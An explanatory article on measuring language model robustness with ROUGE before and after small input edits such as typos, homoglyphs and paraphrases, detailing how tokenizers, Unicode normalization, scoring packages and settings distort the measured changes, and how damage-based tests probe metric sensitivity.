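# Measuring language model robustness with ROUGE before and after adversarial edits

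## What ROUGE measures and how the before-and-after test works

ROUGE is a family of automatic scores that measure, from 0 to 1, how much wording a machine-written text shares with a human-written one. Researchers built it to grade summaries and now also use it to test robustness, meaning how well a language model performs when someone alters its input. They first score the model's output on the original input. Then they make an adversarial edit to the input, which is a small change, such as a typo or a synonym, that preserves the meaning for a human reader, and score the new output. If the score falls, they usually conclude that the edit hurt the model's performance.

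ROUGE scores grew out of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of contests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran starting in 2001. Research groups submitted summaries of the same news articles, and people graded them. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple version of this grading would take more than 3,000 hours. Lin wrote the ROUGE package to stand in for the human graders, which is why its full name is Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation.

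*An Introduction to DUC-2004*, a set of slides by Over and Yen, describes the human grading that ROUGE was meant to replace. An assessor compared the machine's summary with a human-written one that had been divided into short units. For each unit, the assessor marked every passage in the machine's summary that expressed some of the same facts, then estimated how much of the unit's meaning those passages carried, in steps of 20%. The coverage score was the average over all units. Seven further questions dealt with coherence, repetition, grammar and other aspects of readability. Lin checked ROUGE only against coverage scores, so it was never a substitute for the readability questions. For one of the 2004 tasks, NIST added unplanned human grading to learn more about what the ROUGE scores meant.

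### From shared words to a score

Take an output of n words and a reference summary of m words (the reference summary is the text, usually by a person, against which the metric scores the output). Let c be the number of matching words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts, a rule known as clipping. An output with five uses of "the" earns two matches from a reference with two. In symbols:

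c = the sum, over every distinct word w, of min(count of w in the output, count of w in the reference)

Precision is c/n, the share of the output's words that have a match in the reference. Recall is c/m, the share of the reference's words that the output recovered. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and for ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, it reduces to something very simple:

F1 = 2 × (c/n) × (c/m) ÷ (c/n + c/m) = 2c/(n + m)

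Lin's original formula measured only recall. That was reasonable at DUC because the organisers cut every summary at a fixed number of bytes, so nobody could gain recall by writing more. Most papers now report F1 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) traces this practice to a 2015 paper by Rush and colleagues and notes that the choice had no empirical motivation.

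A text's F1 score depends partly on its length. In *PATENTWRITER*, Shomee, Maity and Medya (2025) asked language models to write patent abstracts. Those from OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 134 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 93 for the human originals. If each token is counted as a word, a 134-word abstract that contained every word of its 93-word reference would score only 2 × 93/(134 + 93), or 0.82.

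Lin gives an example of how matching single words ignores their order. The reference is "police killed the gunman". One output reads "police kill the gunman" and another reads "the gunman kill police". Each matches three of the four words, so both have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75, although the second reverses who killed whom.

ROUGE-2 applies the same calculation to bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive words. Both outputs share only one of the reference's three bigrams, "the gunman", so they tie again at 0.33.

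ROUGE-L replaces c with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This is the first measure on which the two outputs score differently, at 0.75 and 0.50.

Papers often report BLEU, chrF and BERTScore alongside ROUGE. BLEU and chrF are overlap metrics, like ROUGE. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the precision of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and penalises outputs that are too short. chrF computes an F-score on short strings of characters, so a misspelt word can still get partial credit. BERTScore is a semantic metric, designed to compare meaning. It uses a neural network to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, then matches the words of two texts by how close their vectors are.

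ROUGE is still the usual metric for summaries. Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE. In *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted 21 papers with "summarization" in the title at ACL 2024, one of those conferences. Of these, 19 used some metric that needs a reference, 71% used ROUGE, and 52% used BERTScore. The two counts cover different kinds of paper, so the drop from 100% to 71% is weak evidence of a decline.

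### The test, step by step

1. Give the model the clean input and keep its output.
2. Score that output against the reference. This is the clean score.
3. Edit the input and run the same model on it with the same instructions.
4. Score the new output against the same reference, with the same software and settings, since ROUGE programs differ in how they treat words. This is the edited score.
5. Compare the two. The absolute change is the edited score minus the clean score. The relative drop is the clean score minus the edited score, divided by the clean score.

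In the patent study, Shomee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first claim of each patent, had it write an abstract, and used the published abstract as the reference. ROUGE-L was 0.30 on clean claims. It was 0.28 after simulated keyboard typos, 0.28 after swaps of neighbouring words, and 0.26 after a neural network replaced some words with others that fit the context. The absolute changes are −0.02, −0.02 and −0.04, which are relative drops of about 7%, 7% and 13%.

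Those percentages are less exact than they look. With two-decimal rounding alone, the 7% could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Chance adds more uncertainty, because many models produce different output on each run and the typos could have landed on other words. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search models, deals with this by averaging its drop rates over five random seeds and showing the spread.

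Papers also differ in how they report the change. The search study uses the relative drop, which is a percentage of the original score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, use the same measure for ROUGE-L, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the edited score to the clean score. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the absolute drop for the worst case in each group of edits. A "drop of 5" can therefore mean different things in different papers. The relative drop also depends heavily on the clean score. A loss of 0.04 is 10% of a clean score of 0.40 but 20% of 0.20.

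Results can also omit whether a score rose or fell. Li and colleagues propose a training method meant to make summarization models more robust, and they list its relative drops without plus or minus signs. With the model BART-base on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the figures are 0.0006 for typos, 0.0015 for synonyms and 0.0057 for paraphrases, with a stated average of 0.0012. The three figures give that average only if paraphrasing moved the score in the opposite direction from the other two edits, so that the changes partly cancelled. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, is 0.0026. By that measure, the method's advantage over SMART, a rival method, shrinks from the reported 81% to about 60%.

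### Editing the input, editing the output

Two different experiments are called robustness tests. In the first, researchers edit the model's input. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, altered the opening sentences of the first article in a set, had the model summarize the set, and measured the change in ROUGE. In the second, researchers edit finished summaries without running the model again. Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, dropped, swapped or replaced words in summaries of company reports and checked whether each metric scored the intact version higher.

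The first experiment edits the input to test the model, and the second damages the output to test the metric. If the ROUGE score stays the same after an input edit, that suggests the model is robust to the edit, provided ROUGE can detect damage. Only the second experiment can establish that it can. If the score stays the same after someone damages the output, ROUGE does not detect that kind of damage.

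### Three texts to compare with

So far the comparison text has been a human-written reference summary, which shows whether the output still shares as much wording with that summary after the edit. Researchers can use two other texts instead.

ROUGE can compare a summary with the source text. The score then shows how much of the source's wording the model reuses, so it measures copying more than quality. The researcher also has to choose between the clean and the edited source, because a typo copied into the summary matches the edited source but not the clean one.

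The other reference is the model's own output on the clean input. This comparison measures how much the edit changed the model's output, but not whether the output got worse. The clean score is always 1 because the text is compared with itself, and any rewording after the edit counts as a loss.

The answers can differ widely. Li and colleagues scored outputs against the human reference with ROUGE-L, and separately measured the word-level edit distance between each model's outputs on the clean and edited inputs, where 0 means identical wording. For BART-base on news, paraphrasing the input changed ROUGE-L by only 0.6%, but the edit distance was 0.89. The new summaries were worded very differently but overlapped the references about as much as the old ones. For T5-base on biomedical articles, typos and deleted words cut ROUGE-L by 32%, while the edit distance was only 0.08. That combination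 suggests the clean score was low, so losing a few matching words caused a large relative drop. Li and colleagues warn that a fall in ROUGE in this biomedical setting may partly reflect valid rewording.

Papers therefore need to name the comparison text, but some are vague about it. Thota and Nilizadeh define their measure as the change in ROUGE between the generated summary and "the original summary". That could mean the human reference supplied with the dataset or the model's summary of the unedited articles, and the same change in ROUGE would support different conclusions in each case.

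### The edits

Thota and Nilizadeh cover most of the common edits, from single characters to whole documents. The patent study adds word swaps and replacements chosen by context. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates edited versions of a text, adds several kinds of rewriting by a language model. The examples below all start from the sentence "Police killed the gunman outside the bank."

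| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Character swap | Police kileld the gunman outside the bank. |
| Character deletion | Police kiled the gunman outside the bank. |
| Character insertion | Police killled the gunman outside the bank. |
| Homoglyph (a look-alike character with a different computer code) | Pоlice killed the gunman outside the bank. (The "o" in the first word is Cyrillic.) |
| Word deletion | Police the gunman outside the bank. |
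| Synonym | Police killed the shooter outside the bank. |
| Replacement chosen by context | Police killed the robber outside the bank. |
| Swap of neighbouring words | Police the killed gunman outside the bank. |
| Paraphrase | Outside the bank, officers killed the armed man. |
| Round-trip translation (into another language and back) | The police killed the gunman in front of the bank. |
| Change of register | Cops killed the gunman right by the bank. |
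| Simplification | The police killed a man with a gun. He was outside the bank. |
| Sentence reordering | The sentence moves from the top of the article to the bottom. |
| Document reordering | The article moves from first to last in a set on the same event. |

Some of these edits change the meaning. Without "killed", the sentence no longer reports a death, and a robber need not be a gunman. If an edit removes or alters a fact in the source, a model that summarizes the edited source faithfully will get a lower ROUGE score even though it made no mistake, because the reference is based on the clean source. Li and colleagues' typo condition has this problem because it deletes words as well as scrambling letters, so we can't tell from its score drops how much harm the misspellings did by themselves.

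Some edits change the meaning on purpose. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of metrics for summaries in several languages, swaps the names in a sentence about Joe Biden and Britney Spears so that Spears becomes the former president, and inserts a line about free cake samples into a report on a new fish species. Such edits are useful for testing a metric, whose score should fall when the meaning changes, but not for testing a model, which would score lower for reading the edited input correctly.

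## What the formula and the scoring software imply for each kind of edit

An edit to the input can affect a ROUGE score only by changing the output text, so we can calculate by hand how much each change of wording lowers the score. In the example below, the reference summary and the clean output are both "the court ruled that the new peace deal was legal". The sentence has 10 words, counting "the" twice, so the clean ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 10/(10 + 10), or 1.00. The other rows show outputs that a model might write after an edit to its input.

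| Output | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the court ruled that the new peace deal was legal | same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the court ruled that the new peace deal was lawful | same | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| the court ruled that the new peace deal was illegal | reversed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| the court ruled that the new peace deal was not legal | reversed | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
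| the new court ruled that the peace deal was legal | changed | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| legal was deal peace new the that ruled court the | lost | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| judges upheld the recent accord | roughly the same | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

"Lawful" and "illegal" get the same score because a word either matches or doesn't. In both outputs nine of the ten words match, so the score is 2 × 9/20, or 0.90. Inserting "not" lowers the score only about half as much, because all ten of the reference's words are still there and the output is just one word longer. The score is then 2 × 10/(11 + 10), or 0.95. A model that reverses the court's ruling can therefore score higher than one that uses a synonym.

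ROUGE-2 scores "not legal" lower than "lawful" because the insertion breaks up the bigram "was legal" and adds two bigrams that match nothing. The output "was now legal" would also get 0.84, so the lower score doesn't reflect negation.

Both reordered sentences score 1.00 on ROUGE-1 because it ignores word order, as in Lin's example of the gunman. Reordering lowers the ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores, but neither metric ranks the outputs by meaning. ROUGE-L gives the sentence about the new court 0.90, the same score as the harmless synonym.

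The paraphrase has the lowest ROUGE-1 score in the table, although a reader would learn nearly the same thing from it. It shares only the word "the" with the reference, so it scores 2 × 1/(5 + 10), or 0.13. A five-word output can score at most 2 × 5/15, or 0.67. Of the 0.87 that the paraphrase loses, 0.33 is therefore due to its length and the rest to its different wording.

A dictionary of synonyms would fix part of this. *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) presented a version of the software that can count synonyms as matches. If its dictionary pairs "lawful" with "legal", the output with "lawful" rises to 1.00, while the one with "illegal" correctly stays at 0.90. Even a dictionary that paired "judges" with "court", "recent" with "new" and "accord" with "deal" would bring the paraphrase only to 2 × 4/15, or 0.53, because the single word "upheld" replaces "ruled that … was legal". Matching synonyms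 also doesn't help with the inserted "not" or the scrambled sentence.

### When the clean output already differs from the reference

Real summaries rarely match their references word for word. Suppose the output and the reference have 50 words each and share 20, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.40. Replacing one of the 20 shared words with an unmatched word lowers the score by 2/100, or 0.02, a relative drop of 5%. Replacing one of the other 30 words with another unmatched word doesn't change the score, even if the new word is badly wrong.

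The score can also rise when the summary gets worse. If the edit leads the model to leave out ten words that aren't in the reference, the score rises from 40/100 (0.40) to 40/90 (0.44), even if those words stated an important fact that the reference omits.

In the court example, suppose the clean output has "lawful" instead of "legal" and scores 0.90. If the edit to the input makes the model write "illegal", the new output also scores 0.90, so the measured change is zero even though the ruling is reversed. If the edit makes the model write "legal", the score rises by 0.10 although the meaning stays the same. Averaging over thousands of articles evens out chance changes like the second, but it can't reveal reversals like the first, because each one adds zero to the total change.

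### How the tokenizer treats look-alike letters

ROUGE's formula doesn't specify how the tokenizer, the part of the program that splits text into words, should work. The choice of tokenizer makes little difference for ordinary English, but it determines the result for homoglyphs.

A common scorer is rouge-score, a Python package from Google that the AI company Hugging Face uses in its evaluation library. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026), a study of emergency warnings in five languages, reports that the package's default tokenizer lowercases the text and keeps only Latin letters and digits. A user on a Hugging Face forum thread, *ROUGE score problem*, traced this rule to the pattern "a-z0-9" in the package's file tokenize.py. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* follows the same rule. It lowercases the text, replaces every run of characters outside a–z and 0–9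 with one space, and splits the text at the spaces.

A Cyrillic "о" is outside a–z, so the tokenizer turns it into a space. If it stands inside "court", the word becomes two fragments, "c" and "urt". The output now has 11 tokens, of which nine match, and its score is 2 × 9/(11 + 10), or 0.86. A human reader sees no difference from the clean output. The size of the penalty depends on where the foreign letters stand:

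| Letters changed to Cyrillic | What is left of the word | ROUGE-1 with rouge-score | ROUGE-1 with splitting at spaces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "o" in "court" | c, urt | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| First letter of "court" | ourt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last letter of "peace" | peac | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second and fourth letters of "peace" | p, a, e | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| All of "peace" | nothing | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Replacing every letter of a word lowers the score less than replacing only some of them. When all five letters of "peace" are Cyrillic, the scorer drops the word and counts the output as nine words, all of which match. The score is 2 × 9/(9 + 10), or 0.95. Two foreign letters in the same word can leave three fragments that match nothing, which lowers the score by more than three times as much. In a study that swaps more and more letters per word, ROUGE scores could therefore fall at first and then partly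 recover, even though the model is only copying the text it was given.

This applies only if the foreign letter reaches the output. If the input contains the Cyrillic "о" but the model outputs "court" in ordinary Latin letters, the score stays at 1.00. A ROUGE drop after a homoglyph edit may therefore come from copied homoglyphs, a worse summary, or both.

Splitting the text only at spaces gives a score of 0.90 in every row, because the altered word counts as one wrong word. That is more consistent, but it also makes "legal." a different word from "legal", so adding a full stop lowers the score by 0.10. Similarly, "peace-deal" becomes one word that matches neither "peace" nor "deal", while rouge-score splits it at the hyphen and matches both.

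The a–z rule also affects English text. It deletes minus signs, so "-3%" and "3%" produce the same token. It splits "3.5" and "5.3" into the same two tokens, so swapping one for the other doesn't change ROUGE-1. Lowercasing merges "US" with "us". The rule can also stop equivalent spellings from matching, since "café" becomes "caf" rather than "cafe". Spacing errors lower the score considerably under either tokenizer. Writing "peace deal" as "peacedeal" gives 2 × 8/(9 + 10), or 0.84, which is lower than the score for "illegal".

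In languages that use non-Latin alphabets, the default rule can erase almost the whole text. Gonella and colleagues found that it kept only about 2% of the tokens in their Bulgarian references and 5% in their Greek ones, mostly digits and names in Latin script. They switched to a tokenizer that recognises letters in any script. In *ROUGE score problem*, a user compared a four-word Arabic sentence with a five-word reference that contained all four words, and the program returned 0 instead of the correct score of 2 × 4/9, or 0.89.

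If the clean and edited scores are both 0, the absolute change is 0 whatever the edit did, so the model can look perfectly robust. If a few names and numbers survive tokenization, the test measures only whether the model still copies those. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) gives the same warning about near-zero scores, and its experiments use the tokenizer of the multilingual model mT5 instead. That tokenizer cuts words into smaller pieces, so a misspelt word may still match in part, and a typo then changes the score by a different amount than it would under whole-word scoring.

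### Which Unicode repair works

The Unicode standard gives each character its own number, so Latin "o" and Cyrillic "о" have different numbers. A scorer can treat them as the same letter only if something converts one into the other first. Two standard tools do this kind of conversion, but only one works on Cyrillic letters.

The first is NFKC normalization, which replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of other characters. It turns the wide "ｃ" used in East Asian typesetting into an ordinary "c", and the joined "ﬁ" into "f" and "i". But the Unicode Consortium notes that normalization leaves most characters unchanged. Cyrillic "о" is one of these because it is a letter of another alphabet that only looks like the Latin "o", so the output with the altered "court" still scores 0.86 after NFKC.

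The second tool is a table of characters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) includes one to help software catch fake names, such as "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а". The table is used to turn each text into a "skeleton". For ordinary left-to-right text, the method separates accents from their letters, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its standard look-alike from the table, and separates accents again. Two texts are confusable if their skeletons are the same. Cyrillic "с" becomes Latin "c" and Cyrillic "о" becomes Latin "o", so the altered "court" matches the original again and the score returns to 1.00.

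NFKC and the confusables table overlap only in part. *confusable detection without nfkc*, by the developer paultendo, counts about 766 look-alikes of Latin letters that NFKC already handles and about 613 that it leaves unchanged. The same developer's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* reports another 31 that the two tools convert differently. One is the old-fashioned long "ſ", which NFKC converts to "s", the letter it stands for, and the table converts to "f", the letter it looks like.

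An invisible zero-width space inside "court" makes rouge-score split the word, just as a Cyrillic letter does. The skeleton method removes the space, but NFKC leaves it in place.

paultendo points out that the confusables table is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. For scoring that is a minor worry, because the program uses the converted text only to count matches and nobody reads it. False matches matter more. The full table also converts some ordinary Latin letters: "m" becomes "rn", so "modem" and "modern" end up with the same skeleton. For English summaries it is safer to apply NFKC first and then convert only the remaining non-Latin look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium also warns that skeletons can change between versions of the standard, so a paper that relies on them should name the version.

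Adding the repair to a scorer can disable the scorer's default cleaning. The ROUGE function in torchmetrics, which Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* documents as an imitation of Google's package, lets users supply their own cleaning function. OpenMMLab's version, which derives from it, has the same option, and its code runs the user's function instead of the default cleaning. A function that only converted Cyrillic letters would therefore switch off lowercasing and punctuation removal, which might also change the clean score.

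A repaired score of 1.00 reflects what a human reader sees, but a software search for "court" still won't find the word with the copied letter. A researcher who cares about that can count the foreign characters in the outputs and report the number separately. This count is more informative than a penalty that varies from 0.05 to 0.18 depending on where the letters appear.

### Scoring programs disagree with each other

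Look-alike letters are unusual, but ROUGE programs also give different scores to the same ordinary news summary. In the largest check of this, *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) searched the full text of 100,582 machine-learning papers, found 2,834 that had computed ROUGE, and examined 831 sets of accompanying code. Only 35% of the 2,834 papers named the ROUGE software they used, and 5% listed its settings. Of those that named their software, 76% named a package with errors.

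To find the errors, Grusky tested 17 packages against ROUGE-1.5.5, Lin's original program. All of them scored the same summaries of about 13,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries came from a simple rule called Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences. Grusky counted a score as incorrect if it differed from the original program's. Only one package was correct throughout, and its makers distribute it together with a faulty one of the same name. These four show how varied the faults are:

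| Package | Incorrect ROUGE-1 scores, stemming off | Incorrect ROUGE-1 scores, stemming on | A known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rouge-score | 0% | 14% | Stems some words incorrectly |
| pyrouge (Heinzerling's version) | 46% | 0% | Always stems, even when the user turns it off |
| ROUGE 2.0 | 98% | 98% | Removes common words by default |
| pyrouge (Johannsen's version) | 100% | 100% | Counts every character as a word |

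Stemming cuts words down to a base form, so that "ruled" and "rules" both become "rule" and match. The result for ROUGE 2.0 is surprising because Ganesan reported checking that its basic scores were identical to the original program's. ROUGE 2.0 removes common words by default, but this explains only a small part of the discrepancy, since 93% of its unstemmed ROUGE-1 scores were still wrong with that setting off.

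The 76% figure counts a package as faulty if any of its scores is wrong. The 755 papers in that group include 183 that named Google's package, whose ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores are exact when stemming is off. The table's percentages show how often scores differ, not by how much. Grusky tested one kind of summary in one language, with the package versions available at the start of 2023. None of these limits affects the finding that most papers report too little detail for anyone to tell whether their scores are right.

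Even correct software gives different scores with different settings. Grusky changed one setting at a time and rescored the same Lead-3 summaries. On a scale from 0 to 100, where one point equals 0.01 on the scale used so far, stemming raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points and removing common words lowered it by 2.21. Reporting recall instead of F1 added 10.88 points. By comparison, the average gap between the five leading models on this dataset was 0.50 points. So when two papers report different scores for their models, the difference can easily come more from the settings than from the summaries.

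*CiteBench* (Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that write the sentences in which one scientific paper describes another, reports that replacing Hugging Face's ROUGE with a package called files2rouge raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points on the same outputs. This happened mainly because files2rouge stems words by default and Hugging Face's version doesn't. Differences in how text was split into words and the removal of common words also affected the scores. The fine-tuned models had ROUGE-L scores between 12 and 17 points, so for many of them 3 points was about a fifth of the score.

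### Which scoring errors cancel out

A robustness test compares a model with itself, so it may seem immune to all this. If the same program scores both outputs, its errors should affect both sides equally. That holds for some errors only. Write the measured change as follows:

measured change = true change + (error on the edited output − error on the clean output)

The part in brackets is zero if the program makes the same error on both outputs. Suppose the correct scores are 0.16 before the edit and 0.14 after it, and a program adds 0.03 to each. It reports 0.19 and 0.17, so the absolute change is still −0.02, but the relative drop falls from 12.5% to 10.5% because the clean score is larger. A program that multiplied every score by the same number would preserve the relative drop but distort the absolute change.

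Scoring the clean and edited outputs with different programs is worse. If a researcher used Hugging Face's package for the clean outputs and files2rouge for the edited ones, the 3-point difference that Funkquist and colleagues found could hide a real drop of the same size. Copying a clean score from an older paper carries the same risk. According to Grusky, files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019, then offered it as an option, and has applied it by default since August 2020. BART's published scores seem to date from when stemming was off. A researcher who edits BART's inputs today and scores the outputs with the current version would also need to rescore the clean outputs with that version.

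The errors that remain in a fair comparison depend on how the edit changed the output. Homoglyphs are the clearest example. The a–z tokenizer makes no error on the clean court sentence, but replacing one letter with a Cyrillic lookalike lowers the score by 0.14, even though the text looks identical. Using the same tokenizer for both outputs doesn't prevent this, because only one contains the Cyrillic letter.

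The effect of stemming also depends on the edit, so Grusky's average of +1.68 points can't be treated as a constant. If an edit leads the model to write "the court rules" instead of "the court ruled", the change lowers the score by 0.10 without stemming and has no effect with it. Replacing "legal" with "lawful" lowers the score by 0.10 either way.

Removing common words, a setting meant to focus the score on content, changes the result more seriously because many lists of common words include "not". If a program drops "the", "that", "was" and "not", six words of the reference remain. The output with "not legal" then loses its negation and scores a perfect 1.00, while the output with "lawful" falls to 5/6, or 0.83.

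Grusky used the version of pyrouge that counts characters as words to raise the Lead-3 summaries from 40.34 to 73.89 ROUGE-1 points, while the best real model in the comparison scored 47.78. In the court example, "illegal" contains every letter of "legal" plus two more, so the output that reverses the ruling scores 2 × 40/(42 + 40), or 0.98. "Lawful" shares only three letters with "legal", so the output with this synonym scores 0.94, and the edit that produced it appears more harmful than the one that reversed the ruling.

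Other errors depend on length or layout. A package that many researchers use for image captions gives recall extra weight, apparently because its programmer confused two settings of the original software. It scores the output with the extra "not" slightly higher than the standard ROUGE-L does (0.96 instead of 0.95) and the short paraphrase slightly lower (0.126 instead of 0.133). So its error changes from too high to too low when an edit makes the model write less.

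ROUGE-L in the original program also depends on where sentences begin and end. When Grusky removed the sentence breaks from the Lead-3 test, ROUGE-L fell by 11.17 points, though every word stayed the same. Google's package has a version of ROUGE-L that treats each line as a sentence. If an edited input leads the model to write one paragraph where it used to write a list, the loss of line breaks alone can lower that score. Splitting both outputs into sentences by the same method before scoring prevents this.

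Random sampling is a last source of error. Google's package can calculate an overall score by repeatedly drawing random samples from the individual scores, and Grusky found that it doesn't fix the random seed, so two runs on identical files can give different overall scores. This hardly matters for a drop of several points, but the plain average of the individual scores is safer for drops as small as those in the news experiment by Li and colleagues, where a typo changed ROUGE-L by less than a tenth of a percent.

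A researcher can catch most of these faults before the experiment by running the scorer on short pairs of sentences, like those in the court example, and comparing its ROUGE-1 scores with scores worked out by hand. The pairs should include the kind of edit the experiment will use, since a program that scores clean English correctly may still fail on a single foreign letter.

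## Tests that damage a summary on purpose to see whether the metric notices

Hand-made sentence pairs reveal which errors ROUGE can miss, but not how often it misses them in real summaries. To find out, researchers damage many finished summaries by a fixed rule and count how often the intact version scores strictly higher:

accuracy = summaries whose intact version scores strictly higher ÷ all summaries tested

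A metric scores 1 if it falls after every corruption and 0 if it never changes, since a tie counts as a failure. A metric that moved up or down at random would score about 0.5.

### Damaged summaries of annual reports

Zmandar and colleagues ran this test on summaries of annual reports from companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. Their test set has 500 reports, and the reports in the full dataset average 52,000 tokens. The summaries came from the best of the summarizers they compared, T5-small, which is a small version of Google's T5 language model.

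They deleted words, swapped neighbouring words, or hid words and used BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, to replace them. They spaced the changes evenly through each text and published the results for the widest spacing, which appears to be one change in every ten words.

| Metric | Words deleted | Neighbours swapped | Words refilled by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.826 | 0.000 | 0.982 |
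| ROUGE-2 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| BERTScore | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.668 |
| BARTScore | 0.636 | 0.600 | 0.656 |
| BLEURT | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.574 |

(BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds one text given another. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings.)

ROUGE-1 scores 0.000 at detecting swapped words because it ignores word order, while ROUGE-2 gets a perfect score because swapping the middle two words of a four-word run changes all three of its bigrams.

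ROUGE-1 gets only 0.826 for deleted words because, as in the earlier 50-word example, deleting unmatched words can raise the score. Deleting k words, of which j had a match in the reference, changes the score to 2(c − j)/(n − k + m), which is lower than the original only if j/k is greater than half the original score. At an original score of 0.50, deleting five words therefore lowers the score if two of them had a match, but raises it if only one did. Zmandar and colleagues also removed common words before computing ROUGE, so deleting "the" had no effect on the score.

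This test was easy for ROUGE-2, which achieved almost perfect accuracy. Any fall in the score counts as a success, however small, and a long summary with a change in every ten words gives the score many chances to fall. The accuracies therefore provide little evidence about whether ROUGE-2 would fall much, or at all, after a single wrong profit figure.

The references also favour exact matching because they are sections copied from the reports, such as the letter to shareholders. T5 predicts how such a section begins, and the system then finds that passage in the report and copies what follows. The output and reference can therefore share long identical passages, where almost any altered word breaks a match, whereas a summary in the model's own words has fewer matches to break.

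Zmandar and colleagues conclude that ROUGE suits summaries that copy from the source and that neural metrics suit summaries that reword it. Their experiment had no reworded references, so it supports at most the first claim.

A different problem with the BERT replacements is that BERT chooses words that fit the context, and some of them keep the meaning. A good metric's score should barely change when "profits rose sharply" becomes "profits rose strongly", but it should drop a lot when the phrase becomes "profits fell sharply". The test counts any drop as correct in both cases, so it penalizes a metric whose score stays the same after the harmless change.

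Nobody rated the damaged summaries, so there is no way to tell how many of the changes made them worse. BERTScore's 0.668 could therefore partly reflect cases where the score was right not to change, although that explanation is less convincing for its 0.608 on deleted words.

### Sensitivity and validity

A metric is sensitive to a kind of change if that change moves its score. It is valid if the score moves in proportion to the harm, so that a harmless rewording doesn't move it at all. The accuracy measure tests only sensitivity. A program that gave 1 to the original summary and 0 to every other text would get perfect accuracy on all three corruptions but would be useless for judging summaries.

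To test validity, researchers need an estimate of the harm. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, got one by asking 15 computer science graduates how much each type of change alters a text's meaning, on a scale from 0 to 10. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with the change in the metric:

deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before)

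In the court example, "illegal" and "lawful" each lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.10. Suppose readers lowered their score by 0.90 for "illegal" and didn't change it for "lawful". The deviation for "illegal" is −0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80, so ROUGE-1 fell far too little. For "lawful" it is 0 + 0.10 = +0.10, so ROUGE-1 fell when it should have stayed the same.

Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates for making deliberate changes to a text and applied them to 25 metrics across six tasks, including summarization and translation. Some templates make intentionally harmless changes, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty" or "2" with "two". For summaries, most metrics reacted too little to reordered sentences, repeated phrases, and nouns replaced by pronouns. For translations, BERTScore and BLEURT reacted too little to negation and to changed names and numbers. The graduates who served as raters judged types of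 change rather than individual texts, so the method can't test whether a metric distinguishes a trivial name swap from a serious one.

The formula also assumes that people and metrics use the whole scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, objects that some metrics have a very narrow range, so all their changes are small. BERTScore is one of these. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The correct summaries averaged 0.84 and a summary of an unrelated article still got 0.80, so no factual error could lower such a score by 0.90. It would be fairer to divide the fall in score by the gap between the scores of the intact summary and an unrelated one.

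### Negation, names and false statements

The experiment by Gabriel and colleagues has the numbers for this calculation. They took 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets and inserted up to three factual errors into each. One set of errors swapped names or pronouns. The other negated verbs or replaced adjectives with their opposites. The table gives the results for the BBC summaries, on a scale from 0 to 100:

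| Metric | Intact summary | Up to three name or pronoun errors | Up to three negations or opposites | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 5.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.56 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L | 9.32 | 9.10 | 9.55 | 4.94 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.21 | 83.26 | 80.08 |

Wrong names lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.28 points, about 5% of the gap between an intact and an unrelated summary. BERTScore fell by 15% of its own gap, so it was more sensitive here, although its raw scores barely changed. Negations and opposites raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, so the false summaries scored higher than the true ones.

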